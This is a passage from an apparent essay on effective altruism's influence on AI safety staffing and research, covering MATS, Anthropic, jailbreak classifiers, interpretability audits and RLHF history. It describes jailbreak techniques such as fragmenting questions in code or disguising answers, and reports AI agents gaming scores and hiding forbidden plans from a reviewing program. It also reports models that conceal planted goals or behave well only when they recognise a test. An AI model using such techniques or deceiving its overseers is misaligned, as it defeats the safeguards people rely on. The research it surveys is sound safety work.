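These answers matter for estimating how much safety work would have happened without MATS. Better skills add to the work that gets done, but a stronger résumé or a good reference may only help one capable applicant beat another to the same job. Résumés, connections and references together got 75 mentions, compared with 32 for skills, though respondents could give more than one answer. When good jobs are scarce, part of MATS's effect is to change who gets them, but the same help adds a researcher if employers would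 hire every good candidate they could find.

The programme also picks people who were already likely to do well. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and MATS made about 120 offers. Roughly 600 reached the final stage, so some 480 promising applicants didn't get an offer. Comparing their later careers with the fellows' would come much closer to measuring MATS's effect than any survey of its graduates, particularly if the comparison were limited to people near the cut-off.

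A single percentage can't show how much individual careers differ. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". But someone had handed him *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and he later took a master's degree and began a PhD in machine learning to prepare for safety work. By 2022 he was doing safety research on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker. MATS may therefore have been essential to Apollo but made little difference to whether Hobbhahn worked on safety. Another person, whom Coefficient Giving's staff asked for a comment, said a career grant and a fellowship had "jumpstarted" their career in AI governance, but that they would probably have got there anyway. If so, EA gave the field some extra months or years of their work, not a whole career.

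### Advice that leads to the companies

Koehler (2025), in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, defends the movement's role in recruitment. She runs the 80,000 Hours website but was writing in a personal capacity. She argues that the field needs people who can rethink their plans, because the best ways to reduce AI risk keep changing. She also argues that a community with explicit moral aims helps its members resist money and hype.

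Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, replied that EA's work on AI safety had become "a talent program for Anthropic". She blamed 80,000 Hours for encouraging the idea that the answer is a high-powered job at an AI company. Ben West, another commenter, also disliked how often effective altruists preferred the pay and status of frontier companies. But he guessed that they made up less than 25% of those companies' trust and safety teams, which mainly deal with misuse, and more than 80% of the staff on the least glamorous safety projects he had worked on. These are one person's impressions, but if they are roughly right, the movement has staffed the small non-profits more heavily than the companies.

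Commenters also disagreed about who counts as shaping AI. One thought nearly all the best contributors to safety held values typical of EA, though he admitted that he knew a lot of effective altruists and that some of his examples wouldn't identify with the movement. His list included Yudkowsky, whose warnings predate EA. Another replied that the people who shape AI are mainly those who build the models, and disputed that almost all of them hold such values. An anonymous reader of Koehler's draft wrote that people no longer need EA to see a reason to work on AI safety, though they did earlier, when the subject seemed strange. On that view, the movement's counterfactual effect on staffing was larger in 2015 than it is now.

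### People who came by other routes

DeepMind's concern with AI safety is older than EA. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace an early connection to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded in 2000. MIRI first tried to hasten AI more capable than people, then turned to countering its dangers in 2005. Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to MIRI's lead donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. DeepMind started in 2010, the year before EA got its name, and Legg had already written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, so EA can't have caused his interest in the subject. The rationalists deserve some of the credit for DeepMind's early concern with safety, but they also helped fund the first company with the stated aim of building human-level general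 AI.

Stuart Russell was a well-known computer scientist and the co-author of the standard AI textbook before he took up alignment. EA donors helped him set up a centre and pay for students, but his reputation and much of his argument were his own. Olah was studying the insides of neural networks at Google before he went to OpenAI, so some form of interpretability research would probably have existed without EA money, though perhaps with fewer people. All three were exceptional researchers, and their careers are weak evidence about the hundreds of less famous people who now work on safety. Coefficient Giving's survey suggests that EA mattered more for them, though there are doubts about who answered it.

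Comparing companies might get around these problems, but the companies differ in their leaders' beliefs as well as their EA links. Anthropic has by far the strongest known EA links, OpenAI has a history of EA money and staff, and Google DeepMind has a long-standing safety group with rationalist connections. Meta and xAI have few known links. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed the fear that AI could cause human extinction, while Musk, who founded xAI, has been warning about dangerous AI for a decade. So xAI at least helps to separate the effect of a founder's worry about AI from the effect of a staff with roots in EA.

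But a company with many safety researchers may have attracted people who would otherwise have done the same work at a rival. Suppose 100 safety researchers would have worked at one of five companies whatever EA did. Spread evenly, they would number 20 at each company. If 60 gather at one company and the rest divide equally, the others have 10 each. The first company now looks six times as serious about safety as each rival, but the industry still has the same 100 researchers. If a single reckless company can cause a catastrophe, the clustering may even have made things worse, because the other four companies have half as many safety researchers as they would have had.

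A good record at Anthropic therefore can't show by itself that EA added any safety work to the industry. A bad record would be more informative, because a company that careful people choose to join should look better than the rest even if EA added nothing. Comparing a single company before and after safety staff arrive or leave also helps, since its founders and business stay more nearly constant, though people often leave because the company is already changing.

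### Why one grantmaker moved to Anthropic

Carlsmith is one example of this sorting, and he has explained his choice publicly. He joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019 and later led the team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. He left at the end of October 2025 and was due to start at Anthropic in mid-November, helping to design the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He wrote that this might be the best way for him to help, but that he wasn't sure and wanted to find out by trying. He felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors because he thought better of its attitude to safety.

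Carlsmith began with an objection to his own job. Most of the risk from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions won't help with those. He gave this objection some weight but still thought the work was worth doing.

Carlsmith imagined today's AI industry with and without Anthropic and felt worse about the version without it. This is a rather weak counterfactual, because it removes Anthropic but leaves its rivals as they are, and they might have behaved differently if they had never had to compete with it. Carlsmith didn't rest the decision on this comparison. He thought that a safety researcher can do good inside a company that does harm overall, and said he knew people for whom that was true.

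He also worried that Anthropic was already taking too much of the safety community's talent, which could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company, and he accepted that joining would add to the problem. To protect his independence, he agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He said that losing the ability to write publicly would be a strong reason to leave. He expected to be more worried about misalignment than most of his new colleagues. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wished he were more confident that it would.

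Readers pressed Carlsmith hardest on his shares. One argued that a person whose work might show a model to be unsafe shouldn't lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith accepted the shares because of the good the money could do if he gave it away, and also for his own security, his freedom and his family. He said he might give them up later. An Anthropic employee said that owning shares hardly affected their judgement, and another reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them.

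According to a further comment, Anthropic matches donations three to one for relatively early employees, on up to half of their shares, and one to one for later employees, on up to a quarter. If much of that money goes to AI safety, the conflict of interest will extend well beyond the staff, because the groups that train and pay the next generation of safety researchers will depend partly on Anthropic's share price.

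## Experiments: what alignment and interpretability research achieved

Grant and career records show that effective altruism helped bring people into AI safety, but what those people achieved has to be judged from their research. Most of the best-documented experiments come from frontier companies, above all Anthropic, which funded the work and largely evaluated it. Effective altruism deserves only part of the credit for Anthropic's results. It also matters whether a company applied each successful experiment to a model that people use, because until then it protects nobody.

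### Blocking dangerous answers

Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to answer questions its developer trained it to refuse. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work on nearly every question in a dangerous field. A novice trying to make a chemical weapon would need reliable answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that worked only occasionally would be of little use.

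Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built a defence for Anthropic in four steps.

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of permitted and forbidden topics. Explaining the properties of household chemicals is on one side of the line, and acquiring restricted chemicals is on the other.
2. A model with no training to refuse wrote questions on all these topics, along with answers.
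3. The researchers used AI to translate and paraphrase these examples and to disguise some of them as known types of jailbreak.
4. They trained two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's prompt. The other scores Claude's answer as it appears and cuts it off if the score gets too high.

They then offered outsiders up to $15,000 to break a prototype by getting it to answer ten forbidden questions. Of the 405 people they invited, 183 took an active part. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, no single jailbreak got answers to all ten, even though an answer counted if it had half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it unusable as a product.

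The researchers tested a more practical version of the classifiers on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a success rate of 86% without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers used 23.7% more computing and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. The researchers had thrown out prompts that failed even on an unprotected model, so the 86% doesn't mean that most jailbreaks worked on Claude at the time. In a sample of prompts from the human attackers, 16% worked on a model with no training to refuse, 14% on one with ordinary safety training and 0.5% on one with both classifiers. Ordinary safety training therefore hardly helped against these attackers, while the classifiers cut their success rate by a factor of nearly thirty.

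Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to show why partial protection might still matter. Their best attacker got full answers to six questions out of ten. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting the full answer needed for each step of a process, the chance of completing ten steps is about 0.6%. The researchers acknowledge that real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, so this is only an illustration.

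People broke the system during a week-long public demonstration in February 2025. Of the participants, 339 got past at least the first of eight questions, and four got past all eight, the first of them on the sixth day. One of the four found a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker wouldn't have, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of fixing weaknesses.

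In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers in place. An update to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) invited people to attack the classifiers on that model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter a harmful question through a computer program and ask Claude to reassemble it. They could also have Claude disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings", which fooled a classifier that read only the answer. Such tricks make Claude less competent. Two attacks that combined them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

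Cunningham and colleagues replaced the prompt checker with a classifier that reads question and answer together. Attackers found 13 serious breaches in 695,000 queries to a version of the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The new system's breach rate was about half the old one's, though two breaches are too few to make the ratio reliable.

Checking everything this way took 50% more compute than the old system, so the researchers added a first stage called a linear probe. As Claude writes, each word produces a long list of numbers inside the model. The probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, which the researchers fit so that harmful exchanges score high. The probe adds almost no compute because the model has to produce the numbers anyway. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a stronger check. The final system used about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier.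 In a trial on real traffic, which didn't affect users, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Over 1,700 hours of attacks, no participant found a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the contest did find some in an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

These classifiers are probably the best evidence that EA-linked safety research made a released model safer. They also pass part of the counterfactual test, because although any company selling a chatbot would want some kind of filter, few customers would ask for one that raised computing costs by a quarter to stop chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues did the work to meet commitments in Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, so concern about catastrophe probably motivated the funding more than customer demand did.

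The benefit is still narrow. The classifiers guard only the models Anthropic runs on its own servers, and the tests covered dangerous questions from users, not a model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic also says it wants better jailbreak defences so it can deploy more capable models. People who think the main danger is the speed of AI development can therefore argue that this research makes releases easier.

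### Does a better safety score mean a safer model?

The jailbreak results are fairly easy to interpret because more capable models aren't automatically harder to jailbreak. Many other safety scores rise as models become more capable overall. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) measured how common this is. Its lead researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that has received grants from Open Philanthropy, so the most systematic evidence for the safety-washing charge came from an organisation with EA funding.

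The researchers reduced the scores of 26 chat models on ordinary tests of ability, such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, to one number per model. This "capabilities score" captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to be less safe.

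| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowing everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Answering hard science questions, also used in research on supervision | 78% |
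| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power or doing harm in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers considered anything below 40% low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly measured general capability. A company could raise its scores on these by training a bigger model and call that progress on safety.

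If the kind of truthfulness that TruthfulQA measures increases with model size, a commercial race would have produced it without any safety researchers. Safety work adds most on the benchmarks with negative correlations, because ordinary progress makes the problems they measure worse.

Companies that can afford larger models may also spend more on safety training, which could produce a high correlation between capability and safety scores even if capability did nothing for safety. The models studied were from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones might rank differently. A high correlation across models also doesn't discredit a method that raises a truthfulness score while the model's other abilities stay the same. Ren and colleagues accept that comparing methods on a single model would help, but say researchers have tended to abandon such norms once a benchmark becomes popular.

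Some of the researchers had a stake in the results. Two had led the creation of HarmBench, which supplied the jailbreak tests, and MACHIAVELLI, and both benchmarks came out well. But Dan Hendrycks, the senior researcher, had also helped create ETHICS, which came out badly.

Ren and colleagues say that effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic especially favored research into supervising AI systems more capable than people. They found that the standard benchmarks for this research are capability tests. They also suggest that applicants for safety grants have a reason to describe capability work as safety work. If so, some of the money EA donors meant for alignment may have paid for capability work, though the researchers didn't measure how much.

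Later research partly supports them. Cunningham and colleagues used GPQA purely as a capability test when they measured how much jailbreaks degrade a model. Ren went on to lead the creation of MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure states things it knows to be false. Unlike TruthfulQA, MASK separates honesty from knowledge.

### Training out known faults

Researchers can also check whether a safety method has side effects on general ability. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study that used AI agents as the researchers. Chen was in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Wen was at Berkeley and Kirchner was on Anthropic's staff.

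The experiment covered ten faults, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent read the relevant research, devised a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It could then read what the other agents had tried and start again, repeating the cycle for up to 48 hours.

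The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For example, if a model passed 60% of a test before training and 80% afterwards, the method had achieved half the possible improvement. The researchers took the geometric mean of the results from the three to five tests for each fault, so a method that brought no improvement on one of the tests scored zero overall. They disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents never saw the test questions.

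For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In tests with Petri, an AI tool that holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison.

Chen and colleagues then paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The contest was uneven, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. People submitted their ideas without seeing results or making revisions, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour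 for a person.

The test closest to a real product used Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had the full training. That is impressive for so little data, but the score covers only the ten faults, and nobody has checked whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

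This experiment didn't change the model that customers use, but it is relevant to Anthropic's argument that safety research requires a company at the frontier. The agents depended on a frontier model, but outsiders could buy access to it, and Chen and colleagues published their code. Only the work on the unreleased version of Opus 4.8 needed a developer's cooperation.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent reran the same method, hoping for a lucky score. In eight, an agent tried to hide a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed its code. The researchers caught these cases by reading the agents' reasoning, but they warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to hide the cheating.

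The more basic limit is that the agents need a benchmark to work towards. Chen and colleagues say that new or rare faults often lack one, including faults that were minor in weak models but could be dangerous in strong ones. Interpretability research is partly an attempt to find such faults.

### Looking inside the model

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Anthropic, March 2025) reports the most direct test of whether interpretability research, which EA donors supported early on, helps with safety.

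The researchers gave a model a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. The goal concerned reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during RLHF. The researchers invented quirks in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and put descriptions of them into the model's training data. They then trained the model to exploit some of these quirks and to conceal its goal. The model also exploited quirks it had encountered only in the descriptions, which suggested that it had learned a general goal as well as specific habits.

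Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model prompts, as a customer would, and failed. Two of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders. The third wasn't allowed to and searched the training data instead, so sparse autoencoders helped but weren't essential.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that translates the numbers inside a model into a form people can read. A concept such as "French" or "flattery" is usually spread across thousands of those numbers, and each number contributes to many concepts. The autoencoder learns to rebuild the numbers from a large dictionary of "features", using only a few at a time. People then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

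Critics say that a planted goal is an easy target. This one left written traces in the training data, but no documents would describe a goal that a model developed by accident. The researchers had also made sure there was a goal to find, whereas a real auditor doesn't know whether one exists. These are fair objections to treating the three successes as proof that companies could catch a scheming model. But without a planted goal, nobody could have known which teams were right. The failure may be more informative than the successes, because if people with ordinary customer access miss an easy target, outside auditors with the same access will probably miss harder ones.

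In the same month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those they had trained the detectors on. Linear probes did better than sparse autoencoders and took little compute, so the team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

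Other tests also cast doubt on sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could match the autoencoders' apparent advantages, such as in spotting poor-quality data. Two of the DeepMind researchers also worked on that paper, so it isn't fully independent. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data built so that those features were known.

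These results don't settle whether autoencoders are useful for audits. A linear probe tests for something that someone has already thought of, while an autoencoder might turn up something nobody was looking for. Still, Anthropic used the simpler tool, the linear probe, in its 2026 jailbreak defence. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio as a source for the technique, and Bengio was already one of the best-known people in machine learning. EA deserves little credit for the invention of linear probes, though it may deserve some for the staff who applied them to this problem.

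By the end of 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards methods that researchers can test on a concrete safety task (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). Nanda pointed to Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet could tell that it was being tested. The method that worked best there was adding or subtracting a single pattern in the model's internal numbers, which is much simpler than decoding them all.

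In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a more ambitious method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their "Jacobian lens" estimates which words a model's internal state makes it more likely to output, whether or not those words appear. The researchers measured how tiny changes to the numbers inside each layer would alter the words that follow, and averaged the effects over a thousand texts. They used these averages to convert the numbers at any point into a ranked list of words. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it counted, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

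The lens also showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" in safety tests where the model's answers didn't mention them. It sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed those patterns, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had been concealing. If this holds up, it weakens every safety claim that rests on good behaviour in tests, including some of the evidence from Petri. To avoid this problem, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made their larger models more aware of being tested.

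The lens found "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to please biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. Researchers had again planted these faults. The method is also approximate. In its basic form it covers only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. *J-Space*, an outside explainer on Hugging Face, provides some independent support with a small reproduction on an open model. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes remarks from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of consciousness inspired much of the work. They are well placed to judge the comparison with the brain, but that doesn't test whether the lens would catch a dangerous model.

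### "Detection is not prevention"

Most interpretability research finds faults without fixing them. In summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, had seven experts grade the AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The panellists questioned the industry's reliance on interpretability and on reading models' written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". The index advised Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as detection. It also listed constitutional classifiers among several constructive attempts to prevent an existential catastrophe that panellists found "entirely inadequate". One panellist was Stuart Russell, whose research centre EA donors helped to fund, so the criticism didn't come from people who dismiss the danger.

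The panel is right that a company that finds signs of deception in a finished model still needs a way to remove the deception. Without one, the company can delay the model, restrict it or release it anyway. A method that works on today's models may also fail on a system that can recognise it and work around it.

The usual reply is that nobody can tell whether prevention works without a way to detect the problem. Suppose a developer trains a model not to deceive people, and it stops deceiving them in tests. It may have become honest, or it may have learned to behave well when it recognises a test. Finding out which requires a test the model can't recognise or a reliable way to look inside it. Chen and colleagues' agents could reduce ten faults only because other people had already worked out how to measure them.

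Detection and prevention also overlap. A constitutional classifier detects harmful content and stops the answer. The July 2026 paper also used its findings to change behaviour. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if it was interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new patterns from its internals largely undid the improvement. The experiment is promising, but it is not evidence about how a released model behaves.

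The two sides probably agree that detection is useful but disagree about how much it justifies. A company can treat better detection as a reason to keep building stronger models, assuming it will notice trouble in time. That is reasonable only if the tools work on dangerous systems, which nobody has shown, and if the company would hold back a valuable model because of what the tools detect.

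## Case histories: research and companies that also sped AI up

Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers had little commercial appeal, which is one reason to credit the people who built them. RLHF is a harder case because it began as alignment research by people close to effective altruism (EA) but also helped turn language models into a mass-market product. Some of the same researchers showed that larger language models would be predictably better, then founded a company to build them. Critics who think EA sped AI up mainly cite these examples. The dispute is mostly about how much sooner AI arrived because of these developments, and whether that did harm.

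### RLHF, from backflips to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high score. In chess the score is obvious, but nobody can write a formula for how helpful an answer is. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Amodei and four others, three of them at DeepMind, had the system learn the score from people's choices.

1. A simulated robot moves about, at first almost at random.
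2. A person watches two clips of it, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to score the robot's behaviour so that the clips people prefer get higher totals.
4. The robot practises to raise its score while people compare new clips, and the cycle repeats.

If the reward model's scores for two clips total *A* and *B*, it predicts that the person will pick the first with probability exp(*A*) / (exp(*A*) + exp(*B*)). That is 50% when the totals are equal and 73% when the first clip leads by one point. Training adjusts the scores to fit these probabilities to the choices people made.

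One person taught a simulated robot to do backflips by making about 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Other researchers had already trained systems on human preferences, and the advance was to reduce the human time required enough to make this practical for large neural networks. The experiments also exposed a weakness when one simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

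Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, with Christiano as a co-author, applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might produce a list of similar requests. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for differing too much from the version that imitated people.

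They called the result InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The small model was much better at doing what people asked, though it contained no more knowledge than the large one. The extra training for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Any company selling a language model therefore had a good reason to add this training.

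OpenAI trained ChatGPT with nearly the same method as InstructGPT, added conversations to the training data, and released it on 30 November 2022. The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, calls RLHF "essential for building the dangerous thing", though he admits that all this might have happened anyway. "Essential" seems too strong, because in the InstructGPT tests a model trained only to imitate human answers already beat GPT-3, and reinforcement learning then improved it further.

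### Christiano's defence and the replies

Christiano answered his critics two months after ChatGPT's release, in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He said the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, to judge a model's actions and train it on those judgements. He wanted to get the basic version working so researchers could move on to the harder problem of judging work that people can't easily check.

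In response to the charge that RLHF had sped AI up, he argued that it hadn't mattered much to companies' revenue, because imitation worked nearly as well. He expected it to matter more as models improved, but thought someone would certainly have developed it by then. He also thought that holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more abruptly. He didn't defend all work called RLHF, and warned against treating progress on it as progress on alignment.

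Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found the first claim baffling so soon after the release of ChatGPT, which he saw as GPT-3 plus RLHF and little else. He guessed that ChatGPT, by setting off a contest between Google and Microsoft, had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that the important changes were a conversational format and easy access for the public, who hadn't noticed how far models had come since GPT-3. He expected that a version trained only to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect.

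The InstructGPT results give Christiano some support, since imitating human-written answers closed a good part of the gap by itself. But this doesn't fully clear the alignment researchers, because those answers came from the same project as the reinforcement learning. The conversational format is easier to credit to others. Google had built the chatbot Meena by January 2020 and its successor, LaMDA, by 2021, but hadn't released either to the public.

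Christiano also defended the hardware overhang argument, which was common at OpenAI in its early days. If AI research moves slowly while chips keep improving, a later breakthrough can use a large stock of hardware at once and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He thought the effect was real, and guessed that avoiding it was worth more than all the extra safety work a slower pace would have allowed. Critics reply that buying more chips leads manufacturers to produce more, so early scaling partly creates the stock it is supposed to use up. The argument would also justify almost any amount of speeding up. Sam Altman has used it to argue for building powerful AI sooner, and later sought enormous investment in new chip factories.

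Commercial pressure would probably have produced some of RLHF's safety benefits anyway. Microsoft, for example, quickly restricted its Bing chatbot in February 2023 after it threatened users. The strongest case for RLHF as safety work is that it let researchers see its failures early, including flattery and the tendency to exploit reward models, and study them for a few years.

### Scaling laws and GPT-3

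In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, which is a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. Loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, text or computing power. It was roughly proportional to *C* to the power −0.05, where *C* is computing power, so each tenfold increase in computing power cut the loss by about 11%. Small drops in loss had come with large gains in what models could do. A company could now estimate a model's loss before spending millions of dollars to train it.

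Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and Tom Brown all worked on that paper and later co-founded Anthropic. Brown was also lead author on the GPT-3 paper, published in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier non-sparse language model.

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, describes how the company came to build GPT-3. Microsoft was about to supply a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips, when a training run on a few dozen was considered large. Dario Amodei wanted to use all of them for a single language model. Many colleagues doubted that it would work, and some argued that scaling up in smaller steps would be more scientific and predictable. Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman supported him for their own reasons.

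According to Hao, Amodei wanted OpenAI to build the largest model it could as fast as it could, then withhold it and use the lead to make it safe. The plan depended on OpenAI withholding the finished model, and Amodei didn't control that decision. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and he left at the end of that year.

Others would probably have found the scaling laws soon anyway, because part of the result was already public. Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had reported in 2017 that errors fall predictably with more data, in language and other tasks. Rivals also followed GPT-3 quickly. DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, at the end of 2020, and Huawei announced a 200-billion-parameter Chinese-language model in April 2021. But both companies had seen GPT-3 first, so these dates don't show when they would have built such large models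 without it.

Hao's evidence suggests that OpenAI's bet on scaling was harder to replace than its research. After GPT-3, Google's research chief, Jeff Dean, urged his division to pool its computing for one giant model, but this didn't happen until ChatGPT alarmed the company's leaders. Meta turned down researchers who asked for similar resources. Hao concludes that no other company invested in scaling without reservation before ChatGPT. That may be a little too strong, since Google finished PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, months before ChatGPT came out. Still, Google wasn't offering these models to the public, and ChatGPT's public release set off the race.

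Even if others would have found the scaling laws, OpenAI didn't have to publish them. Henryaj compares the episode with the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb, kept his findings secret and urged colleagues to do the same. But a French team published its results in 1939 despite his appeals. OpenAI had a similar experience in 2019, when it held back the full GPT-2 for nine months and outsiders built their own version from the published description. A delay of months can still be worth having, but it lasts only until one capable group decides not to wait.

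It is less clear how much of this was due to effective altruism. Amodei had been close to the movement for a decade, but Sutskever had believed in larger networks since his student days, and Alec Radford had built the first GPT with no publicly known EA motive. EA-linked people were among the strongest advocates of scaling at OpenAI, but they needed the agreement of the company's leaders.

### Anthropic as a competitor

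The best evidence that Anthropic tried not to speed up the race is its decision in 2022 to keep the first Claude for research. If it had released Claude that summer, it might have had ChatGPT's success months before OpenAI. The company also said in 2023 that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

Anthropic was soon competing hard. In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained an investor pitch in which the company planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. The pitch also predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch, which sounds much more like a race with one winner than a race to the top.

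Anthropic's releases over the next two years were modest advances. In 2023 Claude could take in about 75,000 words at once, about three times as much as ChatGPT. Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. That October Anthropic became the first frontier company to offer a model that could operate a computer by moving the cursor and typing. By 2026 Anthropic was well ahead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a post in which Amodei wrote that holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

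A company can also speed up a field by bringing more money into it. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. More revenue pays for more computing power, which is used to build better models. Some of Anthropic's customers would have bought from OpenAI instead, so only part of this money is new to the industry, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

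In the race model, a third company makes a leader less careful. This is hard to check against what rivals did, because OpenAI, Google and Meta already had reasons to race each other after ChatGPT. Anthropic probably had little effect on them in 2023, when it was behind, and more once it had the better product.

### METR's measurement

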